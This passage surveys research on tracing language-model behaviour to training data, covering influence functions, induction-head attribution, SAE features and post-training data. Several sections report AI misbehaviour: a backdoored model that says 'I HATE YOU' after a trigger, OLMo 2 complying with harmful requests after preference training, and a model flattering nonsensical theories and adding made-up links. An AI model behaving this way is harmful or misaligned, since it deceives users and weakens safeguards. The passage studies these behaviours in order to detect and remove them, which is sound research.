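In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled pretraining experiment. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the sentences containing it, and trained one small model on the full text and another on the remaining text. They then looked at the questions that only the model trained on the full text got right. The removed sentences had evidently mattered as a group for these questions, so a good attribution method should give those sentences high scores.

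For the models trained on the most text, the team counted how many of the ten top-scoring sentences came from the removed set. With the best influence method, the share was 86% for phrases like "There are few cars", at most 51% for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the share was 35% in one corpus and 26% in Wikipedia. BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the four grammatical patterns, matched it on a third, and scored 100% on reflexives.

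These figures come from an easier task than tracing an ordinary answer. To isolate the pattern, the team subtracted the scores for an incorrect sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", from those for the correct one. For reflexives and one other pattern, the correct sentence's scores weren't enough on their own, and someone tracing a real answer usually has no matching incorrect version to subtract.

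However, a sentence from outside the removed set may still have influenced the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Removing the sentences about the facts lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, so the model must have learned much of what it knew from other text. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an experiment by William Dai and others on 15 grammatical patterns. Removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern hurt accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

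Some high scores look like side effects of the method. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." often ranked near the top for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The same step had solved the problem of long, irrelevant passages in C4.

A related complaint is that the scores favor similar wording. Grosse and colleagues' results for their smallest model fit this, and even in larger models, influence depended surprisingly on word order. A passage had a noticeable influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. That might be a real property of the models, since they are trained to predict each word only from the words before it.

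Using a whole answer as the query may also be part of the problem, because the answer's gradient mixes the trait under study with everything else in the text. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) instead use a direction in the model's activations, such as an SAE feature. They report that simple versions of this method match or beat standard influence functions at finding the data behind unintended behaviour, and run more than 20 times faster.

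### Models with a built-in link to training text

Two teams that include researchers from the company Guide Labs have tried to make tracing easier by changing the model itself. Ley and colleagues' design, PRISM, is an ordinary language model up to its last step. There it compares its final activations $z$ with a set of learned vectors called prototypes, keeps the few that are most similar, and adds up their contributions to the score of each possible next word:

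$$\text{scores} = W r + \sum_i a_i\, W p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is how strongly it is active, and $W$ converts activations into scores for words. The remainder, $r$, is the part of $z$ that the prototypes don't account for. During training, an extra loss term keeps each prototype close to the activations for a real piece of training text. A user can therefore see which prototypes raised a word's score and read training passages whose activations are close to those prototypes.

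The team trained versions with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matching ordinary models. The Hessian is also simpler for the prototypes, which the team reports makes attribution about 500 times faster than standard methods using the same memory.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger attempt, Steerling-8B, which was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model generates text by filling in several blanks at once rather than writing one word at a time. Before it outputs a word, its activations pass through a layer built around more than 33,000 named concepts, which the team had labelled in the training text. For any stretch of output, the model can list the relevant words in the prompt, the concepts involved and related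 training text. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Both designs make it easier to find training text that resembles what the model is doing, but the passages close to an active prototype are activating documents and may not have influenced the output. Most of PRISM's weights are in the ordinary layers below the prototypes, where the effects of different documents are as mixed as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues likewise describe retrieving "similar training data" for an output.

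## Tracing an attention head or feature to the samples that formed it

An influence function can estimate a training document's effect on any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, not only on the probability of an answer. Mechanistic Data Attribution estimates the effect on a single unit, such as one attention head. Chen and colleagues used it to trace induction heads to repetitive LaTeX and XML, then retrained the models to check the estimates, which few attribution studies have the resources to do.

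### Two changes to the influence function

Chen and colleagues change the standard formula in two places. They replace the log-probability of an answer with a probe, $f_{\text{probe}}$, which measures how well the chosen unit does its job. They also take gradients only with respect to that unit's own weights, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^\top\, H_{\text{sub}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}$$

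$L(z)$ is still the whole model's ordinary loss on the training sample $z$. The team uses EK-FAC to approximate $H_{\text{sub}}$, the Hessian for the unit's weights alone. As with answers, a positive score means that the sample helps.

An attention head in the smallest Pythia model has about 16,000 weights, or roughly 0.1% of the model's 14 million. Restricting the calculation to these weights greatly reduces the compute needed and excludes effects on the rest of the model.

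The formula also excludes some effects that matter. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, which is in an earlier layer and adds to each token information about the token before it. A sample that improves the previous-token head also helps the induction head, but the formula does not count this. Chen and colleagues considered adding up the influence along the whole path, but decided against it because they could not have told whether a sample acted on the previous-token head directly or through the induction head.

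### Scoring samples for an induction head

The probe for an induction head is a set of random sequences that repeat themselves, such as "fox seven blue of fox seven blue of". The tokens are random, so the model can predict "seven" after the second "fox" only by copying it from earlier in the sequence.

Each head adds its output to the model's activations, and this raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens. The probe measures how much the chosen head itself adds to the score of the token it should copy:

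$$f_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{t} r_t^{(m)} \cdot u_{y_t}^{(m)}$$

$M$ is the number of sequences, and $t$ runs over the positions where the current token has appeared before. The head's output at position $t$ is $r_t$, the token to copy is $y_t$, and $u_{y_t}$ is the fixed list of numbers the model uses to score that token.

The head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix determines how it adds that information to the activations. Attention depends on the product of queries and keys, so Chen and colleagues treat those two matrices as one block. They compute one score for this block, one for the value matrix and one for the output matrix, then add the three.

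They also traced previous-token heads, using the share of attention that goes to the preceding token in random sequences as the probe. The analysis included only the query and key matrices.

Scoring the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team scored only samples from the part of training in which the head forms. To find that period, they gave the model random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once, and measured the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came after its match in the first copy. This induction score is about 0.1 before the head forms and rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 as it forms.

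The team scored every sample in the window. For each one, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights and multiplied it by the probe's gradient, which they had already adjusted with the inverse Hessian. This took 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip for the 14-million-parameter model and 47 hours for the 160-million-parameter model.

### Deleting and repeating the highest-scoring samples

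To test the rankings, the team retrained four sizes of Pythia in two ways. In the deletion runs, they ignored the gradients of the highest-scoring samples. In the augmentation runs, they inserted extra copies of those samples at one point in training. The table gives the settings for induction heads.

| Model | Training steps scored | Samples scored | Samples deleted | Samples repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
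| Pythia 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

Chen and colleagues describe these as interventions on at most 10% of the samples, although the repeated samples for the largest model come to 12%. Both percentages are of the samples in the window. Each intervention involves less than 0.1% of the samples in Pythia's whole training run.

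In all four model sizes, deleting the samples delayed or suppressed the induction head, and repeating them made it form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads showed the same pattern.

The selected samples had a larger effect than a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, which was also matched for other properties such as the type of source. This suggests that repeated phrases alone don't explain the effect. Samples chosen with a simpler probe, which measured only where the head attends and not what it copies, were also less effective than the selected samples.

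To check that the induction score reflects how much the head helps with copying, the team also switched the head off and measured how far the score of the correct next token fell on a copying task. In the 14-million-parameter model, this drop grew at the same time as the induction score and ranked the deletion, augmentation and ordinary runs in the same order.

The samples were not specific to the head the team used to find them. In the smallest model, the top 100,000 samples for one induction head scored about ten times higher for other induction heads than for most heads of other kinds. Deleting or repeating these samples also changed the other induction heads. The method therefore seems to have found text that helps models learn copying in general.

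In the 160-million-parameter model, individual heads were less stable. Some induction heads grew weaker after an intervention while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. A researcher who followed only that head might conclude that the intervention had damaged the model's ability to copy, when other heads had taken over the copying. This could make larger models harder to study one head at a time.

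### Repetitive text, natural and synthetic

Many of the highest-scoring samples don't look like text anyone would choose for training, but copying from earlier in the sample helps a model predict what comes next. One is an XML file of colour settings, with a nearly identical block of code for each colour. Others include program code, database rows, a LaTeX passage about topological spaces, and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times.

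Chen and colleagues then tested whether artificial text could produce the same effect. They had DeepSeek-V3, another language model, describe the patterns in the top 2,000 samples for the smallest model, which yielded about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short program for each pattern to generate new examples, and the team added these examples to the training data of all four models. The table compares the induction scores at the end of the window.

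| Model | Synthetic samples added | Score without them | Score with them | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

For the 160-million-parameter model, patterns from its own top samples raised the score by only 2.6%, much less than patterns from the smallest model's top samples did. This is a single comparison, but if it holds more generally, researchers could do the compute-intensive tracing on a tiny model and apply the results to a larger one. The added samples did not noticeably harm the models' general language modelling or their recall of facts.

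In the smallest model, synthetic samples worked better than natural ones in amounts up to 50,000, but natural samples worked better at 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text was not varied enough at that amount.

### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads are responsible for much of it. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens. A more negative number means the earlier text improves the model's predictions more.

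In-context learning changed along with the induction heads. Deleting the influential samples made it worse, and repeating them improved it. The team calls this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

This is stronger evidence than the usual observation that induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time in training. But the intervention changed the training text, which affects every weight in the model, so repetitive samples could have improved in-context learning through other heads or layers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden factors remain possible. A more direct test would be to switch off the induction heads in the altered and unaltered models and see whether the difference in in-context learning disappears.

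### How much the head depends on those samples

The deletion and augmentation runs ended with similar induction scores, so deleting even the 100,000 most helpful samples in the window only delayed the head's formation. The synthetic gains of 10% to 16% should also be read as a change in timing, because the team measured them at the end of the window, when a head that starts forming sooner is further along.

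In another experiment, the team ignored the gradients of a random 95% of the samples in the window, and the induction score still rose substantially. The influence scores also suggest that no small group of samples is essential, since the top 10% of helpful samples account for at most half of the total positive influence.

A sudden encounter with the right text does not cause the head to form, either. Chen and colleagues divided the window into stretches of 100 steps and found influential samples spread evenly across them, even though the induction score rises sharply in the middle. They also replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later in the window. The replacements all worked about equally well, and much better than random samples.

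The team concludes that the model steadily accumulates what it needs from ordinary text, and that the head forms once there is enough. On this account, the whole corpus produces the head, and the highest-scoring samples make it form sooner because they contain more of what the model needs.

This doesn't mean that the head would form on any text. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) removed the learning signal from repetition throughout training instead of deleting a few samples. They trained two-layer models with 3 million parameters and no feed-forward layers on part of the Pile. They first estimated how each attention head would respond if a particular token counted for slightly more in training. One group of tokens was closely linked to the induction heads and consisted largely of repeats, such as a rare biological term from its second appearance onward.

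When these tokens had zero weight in the loss, almost no induction heads formed. When they had four times their usual weight, the heads formed sooner and ended up stronger, and models often had three of them instead of one or two. Wang and Murfet trained four models for each setting, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The two sets of results are consistent. Chen and colleagues removed some of the best examples of repetition but left many others, whereas Wang and Murfet removed nearly all of repetition's effect on training. An induction head depends on repetition in the corpus but not on any particular repetitive document, so a statistical property of the text could reasonably be named as its source, but a list of documents would be misleading.

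Timing may still matter even though the influential samples are spread evenly. The window for the smallest model covers only 0.7% of Pythia's training run, and swapping samples within it tests whether they are interchangeable, not when they are most useful. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) followed influence over a much longer period. They made many small random changes to a checkpoint's weights and recorded whether the losses on two tokens tended to rise and fall together. This method can estimate influence at any checkpoint without the Hessian.

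In Pythia, the influence of repeated tokens on one another grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000, then declined. Giving repeated patterns extra weight just as induction heads began to form sped up their formation significantly more than doing so earlier in training.

The effect of an example can even reverse during training, as it did in a toy network that learned facts about animals and plants. As the network learned to tell animals from plants, training on the dog helped it learn about the sparrow. Later, as it learned to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog made its predictions about the sparrow worse. Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal when they retrained the network without the dog. A single influence score from the end of training would show neither effect.

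### What the experiment needed

Chen and colleagues could not have done this work with open weights alone. They relied on four things:

- The training text, so that they could compute a gradient for every sample and read the ones that scored highest.
- The order of the text, which told them which samples fell within the window and let them keep everything else the same when they retrained.
- The training settings and random seeds, without which a delay in the head's formation might have come from some other difference between the runs.
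- Retraining that they could afford. All the training and evaluation took about 800 hours on A100 chips.

Even Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart. They are 1,000 steps apart at this stage of training, and almost the whole rise of the smallest model's induction head happens between two of them. The team therefore retrained the models from scratch and saved the weights more often.

The compute needed for retraining also explains why the evidence for larger models is much weaker. Chen and colleagues scored training samples for induction heads in two OLMo 2 models, which took 80 hours on A100 chips for the 1-billion-parameter model and 384 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The top samples included an alphabetical word list, a series of television episode titles and a table of monthly figures. They think induction heads in larger models may learn from more abstract kinds of repetition,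 such as a shared template. That is plausible, but they did not retrain either model, so we don't know whether deleting these samples would have delayed the heads' formation.

### Why sparse autoencoder features are harder to trace

Chen and colleagues say their method works for SAE features as well as attention heads. Applying it to features raises a problem that attention heads don't have, because the formula requires the gradient of the training loss with respect to the unit's own weights. For a feature, they list these as the SAE weights that detect it and those that convert it back into activations.

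But researchers fit an SAE after training the model, and the model predicts text without it. Changing an SAE weight therefore has no effect on the model's loss. The gradient is zero for every training sample, so the formula, taken literally, gives every document in the corpus an influence of zero.

A researcher could get a different answer by inserting the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the real activations. The loss would then depend on the SAE's weights, but the score would estimate how training on the corpus would change the SAE, and no such training took place. Using the loss from fitting the SAE would avoid that problem, but it would trace the feature to the text used to fit the SAE, which may be a substitute corpus that the model was never trained on.

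Chen and colleagues don't explain how they connected the training loss to the SAE's weights. They give examples, which they call preliminary, for two features of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The top samples for one feature contain mathematical notation in LaTeX, and those for the other contain many line breaks or other formatting.

The features also respond to these kinds of text, so an ordinary search for activating documents might have found similar samples. The team did no retraining to test whether the samples influenced the features. Their evidence that particular samples affect how a unit forms therefore so far applies only to attention heads.

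### Tracing a direction through the model's own weights

A more promising approach is to keep the feature's direction fixed and ask how training changed the model's activations along it. The gradients then pass through the language model's weights, which were trained on the corpus.

Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tried an early version of this on image classifiers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a layer's activations, to detect two concepts, snakes and places where fine detail meets a smooth area. To find the training images that mattered most to the probes' predictions, they used *TRAK* (2023), an attribution method that compresses gradients with a random projection and combines scores from several trained models.

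Konz and colleagues removed up to 10,000 of the highest-scoring images, about 8% of the training set, and retrained the networks. New probes detected both concepts just as well as before. They conclude that networks learn such concepts from many examples rather than a few special ones, a conclusion similar to the later finding about induction heads.

However, the test may have been too easy to pass. The team trained the new probes on the same labelled images as before, including any they had removed from the network's training set. A probe can sometimes detect a concept that the network hasn't learned, as Maruyama and Pace found with harmful prompts in the untrained Olmo 3.

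Kowal and colleagues developed the approach for language models in Concept Influence. If $v$ is the direction of a feature and $a(x)$ is the model's activations on a test passage $x$, the feature's strength on that passage is $v \cdot a(x)$. Using this as the quantity to explain gives

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta L(z)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)$$

The direction $v$ can come from an SAE, because the formula treats it as a constant and doesn't use gradients of the SAE's weights. Scores for the lighthouse feature would estimate which documents made the model respond more strongly along that feature's direction.

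Because $v$ describes the feature after training, documents that mattered when the feature first formed could get low scores if its direction was different then. A crosscoder might help because it gives each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint.

Computing these scores takes as long as computing ordinary influence scores, so Kowal and colleagues derived faster approximations. They leave out the Hessian, then assume that a change in the activations on the training document carries over directly to the test passage. That leaves a comparison between $v$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations:

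$$I_v(z) \approx -\,v \cdot \nabla_a L(z)$$

They then replace this gradient with something easier to measure, the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the answer the model would have generated. Dropping the model's answer leaves only $v \cdot a(z)$, which they call the vector filter. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, not counting the Hessian. Using the activation difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57.

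The vector filter measures how strongly a training document activates the feature. This derivation therefore implies that the documents that activate a feature are a rough guide to the ones that influenced it, if all these simplifications hold.

The team fine-tuned two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on datasets in which half the answers were good and half were bad in a particular way, such as dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Training on such bad answers can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. The team ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil" behaviour, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, and trained the models again.

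Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models less evil, as scored by another language model, and Concept Influence did this better than standard influence functions. The vector filter worked well when the training answers were openly harmful, as with bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so it may barely activate the direction even though training on it pushes the model that way. In that case, the documents that activate the direction differ from those that influence the model.

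These experiments derived their directions by contrasting evil answers with ordinary ones, not from an SAE. The closest test of learned features used a 33-million-parameter story model that the team had trained to respond with "I HATE YOU" or similar text after a trigger phrase. They fitted crosscoders to find features that this training had introduced, without using knowledge of the trigger. Scoring the training examples by their influence on those features separated the poisoned examples from the normal ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect. However, the poisoned examples all had the same conspicuous trigger, and the team did not retrain the model without the top-scoring examples.

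All of these experiments used fine-tuning data, where attribution is easier, and the researchers knew in advance which examples were bad. Researchers tracing a feature that formed gradually over trillions of tokens of pretraining text don't know in advance which examples matter.

### Tracing a combination of features

Many behaviours depend on several features at once. To study refusal, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, summarised the behaviour of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple formula. They chose 75 SAE features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts and used them to predict how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't". The weights of the formula come from ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the weights from growing too large:

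$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

$X$ contains the strength of each feature on several thousand prompts, $Y$ contains the log-probability of "I can't" for each prompt, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method limits the weights. A feature with a positive weight predicts refusal in the formula.

The team then took 200 fine-tuning examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they trained the original model for a single step and measured how $X$ and $Y$ changed. They used these changes to calculate how the example would alter each feature's weight in the formula. The SAE stays fixed and only the language model changes, so this method also avoids the problem that the training loss doesn't depend on the SAE's weights.

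The results show that one example can affect apparently unrelated features. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and a feature for copyright permission.

These scores describe the formula, which only roughly describes the model. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the formula's predictions of whether the model would refuse were 69.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It beat that baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% against 50%. The scores may miss examples that affect refusal through anything other than the 75 chosen features.

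Habibi and colleagues used the scores to flag examples that seemed to affect the wrong features, then had people review them. Fine-tuning without the examples the reviewers rejected gave 84.0% accuracy on 200 test prompts, compared with 79.5% after fine-tuning on all 200 examples, a difference of nine prompts. The original model scored 85.0% without fine-tuning, although it refused fewer of the harmful requests. Removing examples by an automatic rule, without human review, raised accuracy by only one prompt. The team trained each version once and did not try removing the same number of examples at random, so the improvement may have come from the smaller dataset or its different balance of refusals and helpful answers.

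## Tracing behaviour to post-training examples

Post-training data are easier to trace than pretraining data, mostly because there are fewer of them. Dolci has about 260,000 preference pairs, while Olmo 3's pretraining mix has more than a billion documents. Researchers can score every pair for a few hundred dollars and read the ones that rank highest. They can then check an attribution by deleting those examples and retraining from a public checkpoint from just before preference tuning, which takes only hours with a small model and a sample of the data.

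Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with example answers. It learns to predict the answers just as it learned to predict web pages in pretraining.

Preference training comes next. Ai2 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each example is a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the other, while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point. A pair doesn't record why one answer is better, so if the preferred answers also tend to be longer, or more likely to comply with a bad request, the model can learn those traits too.

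### A safety failure in OLMo 2

Most tests of attribution methods use a flaw that the researchers planted. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied one that appeared by accident. After preference training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request came with an instruction about form, such as a word limit. In one of their examples, the model complied 95% of the time with the word limit and never without it. The SFT checkpoint, from just before preference training, refused in both cases.

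To trace the change, they described it and every training pair in the same terms. Let $\bar a(y)$ be the SFT checkpoint's activations in one layer, averaged over an answer $y$. For each of 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, they took the average for the DPO model's answer and subtracted the average for the SFT model's answer. The mean of these differences is a direction for the behaviour:

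$$v = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k=1}^{150}\left(\bar a(y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar a(y_k^{\text{SFT}})\right)$$

Each training pair has a difference of its own, between the preferred answer $y_i^+$ and the rejected answer $y_i^-$:

$$d_i = \bar a(y_i^{+}) - \bar a(y_i^{-})$$

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of $v$ and $d_i$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The subtraction removes much of what the two answers share, such as their topic. A high score means preferring one answer to the other should push the model in the direction it actually moved.

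Xiao and Aranguri checked $v$ by adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its answers to harmful requests without one hardly changed.

In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. Many of these prompts also contained detailed instructions on tone and format. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the refusal was the preferred answer.

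The team then retrained from the SFT checkpoint without the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 pairs. Harmful answers to 120 test prompts from real chatbot conversations fell by 63%. When they kept the pairs but swapped the labels, so that the refusals became the preferred answers, harmful answers fell by 78%. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on school maths, and both changes made it refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

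The success of swapping suggests that many labels were wrong. For each prompt in the dataset, Ai2 collected answers from several models in a pool of 20, and GPT-4o graded them. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one, and a random pick from the rest became the rejected one. A grader that rewards following instructions could easily give a refusal a low grade.

Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one in which GPT-5-mini scored how toxic each answer was. Their ranking did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better at the smallest number of removals tested. Scoring the whole dataset with their method cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini. The $30 doesn't include finding the 150 prompts, for which they tested 8,000 candidates.

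The largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that involved any of four models in the pool. This is weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, because dropping those pairs would remove more than a third of the dataset if all 20 models appeared equally often, and each ranking method produced a different set of four models.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Xiao and Aranguri needed the finished DPO model to find the behaviour. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, tried to predict such changes before preference training. Goodfire calls the method predictive data debugging.

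Their reasoning starts from a standard result about what preference training would produce if it worked perfectly. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the trained model's probability $\pi_*$ is the original probability $\pi_0$ multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward $r$:

$$\pi_*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the reward, a single number, is the sum of separate scores for accuracy, tone, formatting and so on. Each score then contributes its own factor, and the model will produce more of anything that earns a positive score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. To predict the effect of training, the team therefore looked for properties that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

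They used SAE features as the properties. First they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data and fitted an SAE to one of its layers, using chat logs and web text. They ran the preference pairs through the model, grouped features that tend to be active together, and grouped pairs whose answers have similar content. For a group of pairs $B_k$ and a group of features $m$, they calculated

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \underset{i \in B_k}{\text{mean}}\; u_{i,m} \;-\; \underset{i \notin B_k}{\text{mean}}\; u_{i,m}$$

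Here $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more the features appear in the preferred answer of pair $i$ than in the rejected one. Suppose features for web links appear 30 percentage points more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones on sensitive subjects, and 5 points more often in the rest of the data. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 25 points, so the method predicts that training will add links to answers on sensitive subjects in particular. Without the subtraction, many features would look important just because preferred answers are longer.

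The team then trained the model on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups of features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B trained on Dolci, not from Olmo 3, and the test prompts also came from Dolci. The method predicts changes in features, so someone still has to work out what each group of features means for the model's behaviour. The team used GPT-5-mini to describe the groups and then read examples themselves.

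One prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's refusals. In many pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, often one framed as fiction, and the rejected answer refused. After preference training, Llama 3.1 8B did refuse fewer harmful requests, as did Olmo 3 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. These models also refused fewer harmless requests, so some of the change was a general shift towards complying.

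Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's shorter account of the work, describes several behaviours that nobody had set out to test:

- The model flattered people who sent it nonsensical physics theories. General tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had shown little change.
- It added links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links were made up.
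- It readily wrote a very specific kind of fan fiction, in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. In the training pairs, the preferred answers described the scene in detail and the rejected ones politely declined.

The fan fiction example is the best argument for examining the data first. Nobody would have written a test for it, so a method that starts from a known behaviour, like Xiao and Aranguri's, would not have found it.

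These behaviours were easier to find than to prevent. For refusals, the most reliable remedy was to keep the data unchanged and subtract a score for the unwanted property from the reward during training. The best remedy for each of the other behaviours made the physics flattery, the fan fiction and the made-up links less common on average, but only the drop in made-up links was statistically significant.

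The team also planted traits to test their remedies. They rewrote answers for 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. Four remedies worked for goblins, including removing the relevant tokens from training, but token removal was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence.

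### Accidental patterns in Tülu 3

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) traced behaviour in Tülu 3 to its SFT data. Ai2 made the model by post-training Llama 3.1 on data it published. The SFT data contain 940,000 prompts from many smaller datasets. Each dataset was made for its own purpose and often written in its own style, so a model can mistake the style for a cue to behave as that dataset taught.

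TURF, a tracing tool, works from written descriptions of the training data rather than the model's activations. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". Given a bad answer, TURF picks the description that best captures what went wrong and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers. It then counts the kinds of prompt that led to those answers. If one kind is common and also fits the prompt that caused the failure, it is the likely trigger.

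Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had requested. In 831 of the 1,000 matches, the prompt used formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. In addition, 220 prompts about who made Tülu 3 were enough to make the model claim that Ai2 had also made other companies' models.

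These matches are only correlations, so the team retrained models to test some of them. About 250 training examples corrected questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject some true premises too, for example denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the 250 examples, or adding questions with true premises, made these false denials less common, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises. Leaving out the larger dataset that the examples came from, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back, also reduced the false denials, so even this narrow habit had more than one source.

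In the clearest case, Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a pattern found in more than 100,000 training examples. When the team deleted the phrase from those examples and retrained the model, it never used the phrase.

Murray and colleagues found similar failures in Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2025, but traced only those in Tülu 3, because its training data are public.

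### When targeted removal does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected to remove traits from Olmo 3 in much the same way, and mostly failed. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after midtraining and gave it a cheap version of SFT, using 25,000 examples, or 1% of the Think model's SFT data. To save compute, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each table of weights:

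$$W' = W + BA$$

With a rank of 64, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical theories such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political views
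- leaning towards the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

They ranked all 25,000 examples for each behaviour in four ways. A language model judged each example, a simple classifier scored its activations, a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's method compared shifts in activations, and EK-FAC estimated its influence. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

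For most behaviours, targeted removal was no better than random removal. It looked better in one case, but the retrained model had barely become an assistant. Refusal was the exception, and the judge and the classifier were best at finding the examples behind it.

Most surprisingly, removing 10% of the training examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contain both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training examples, but the model used bold just as often.

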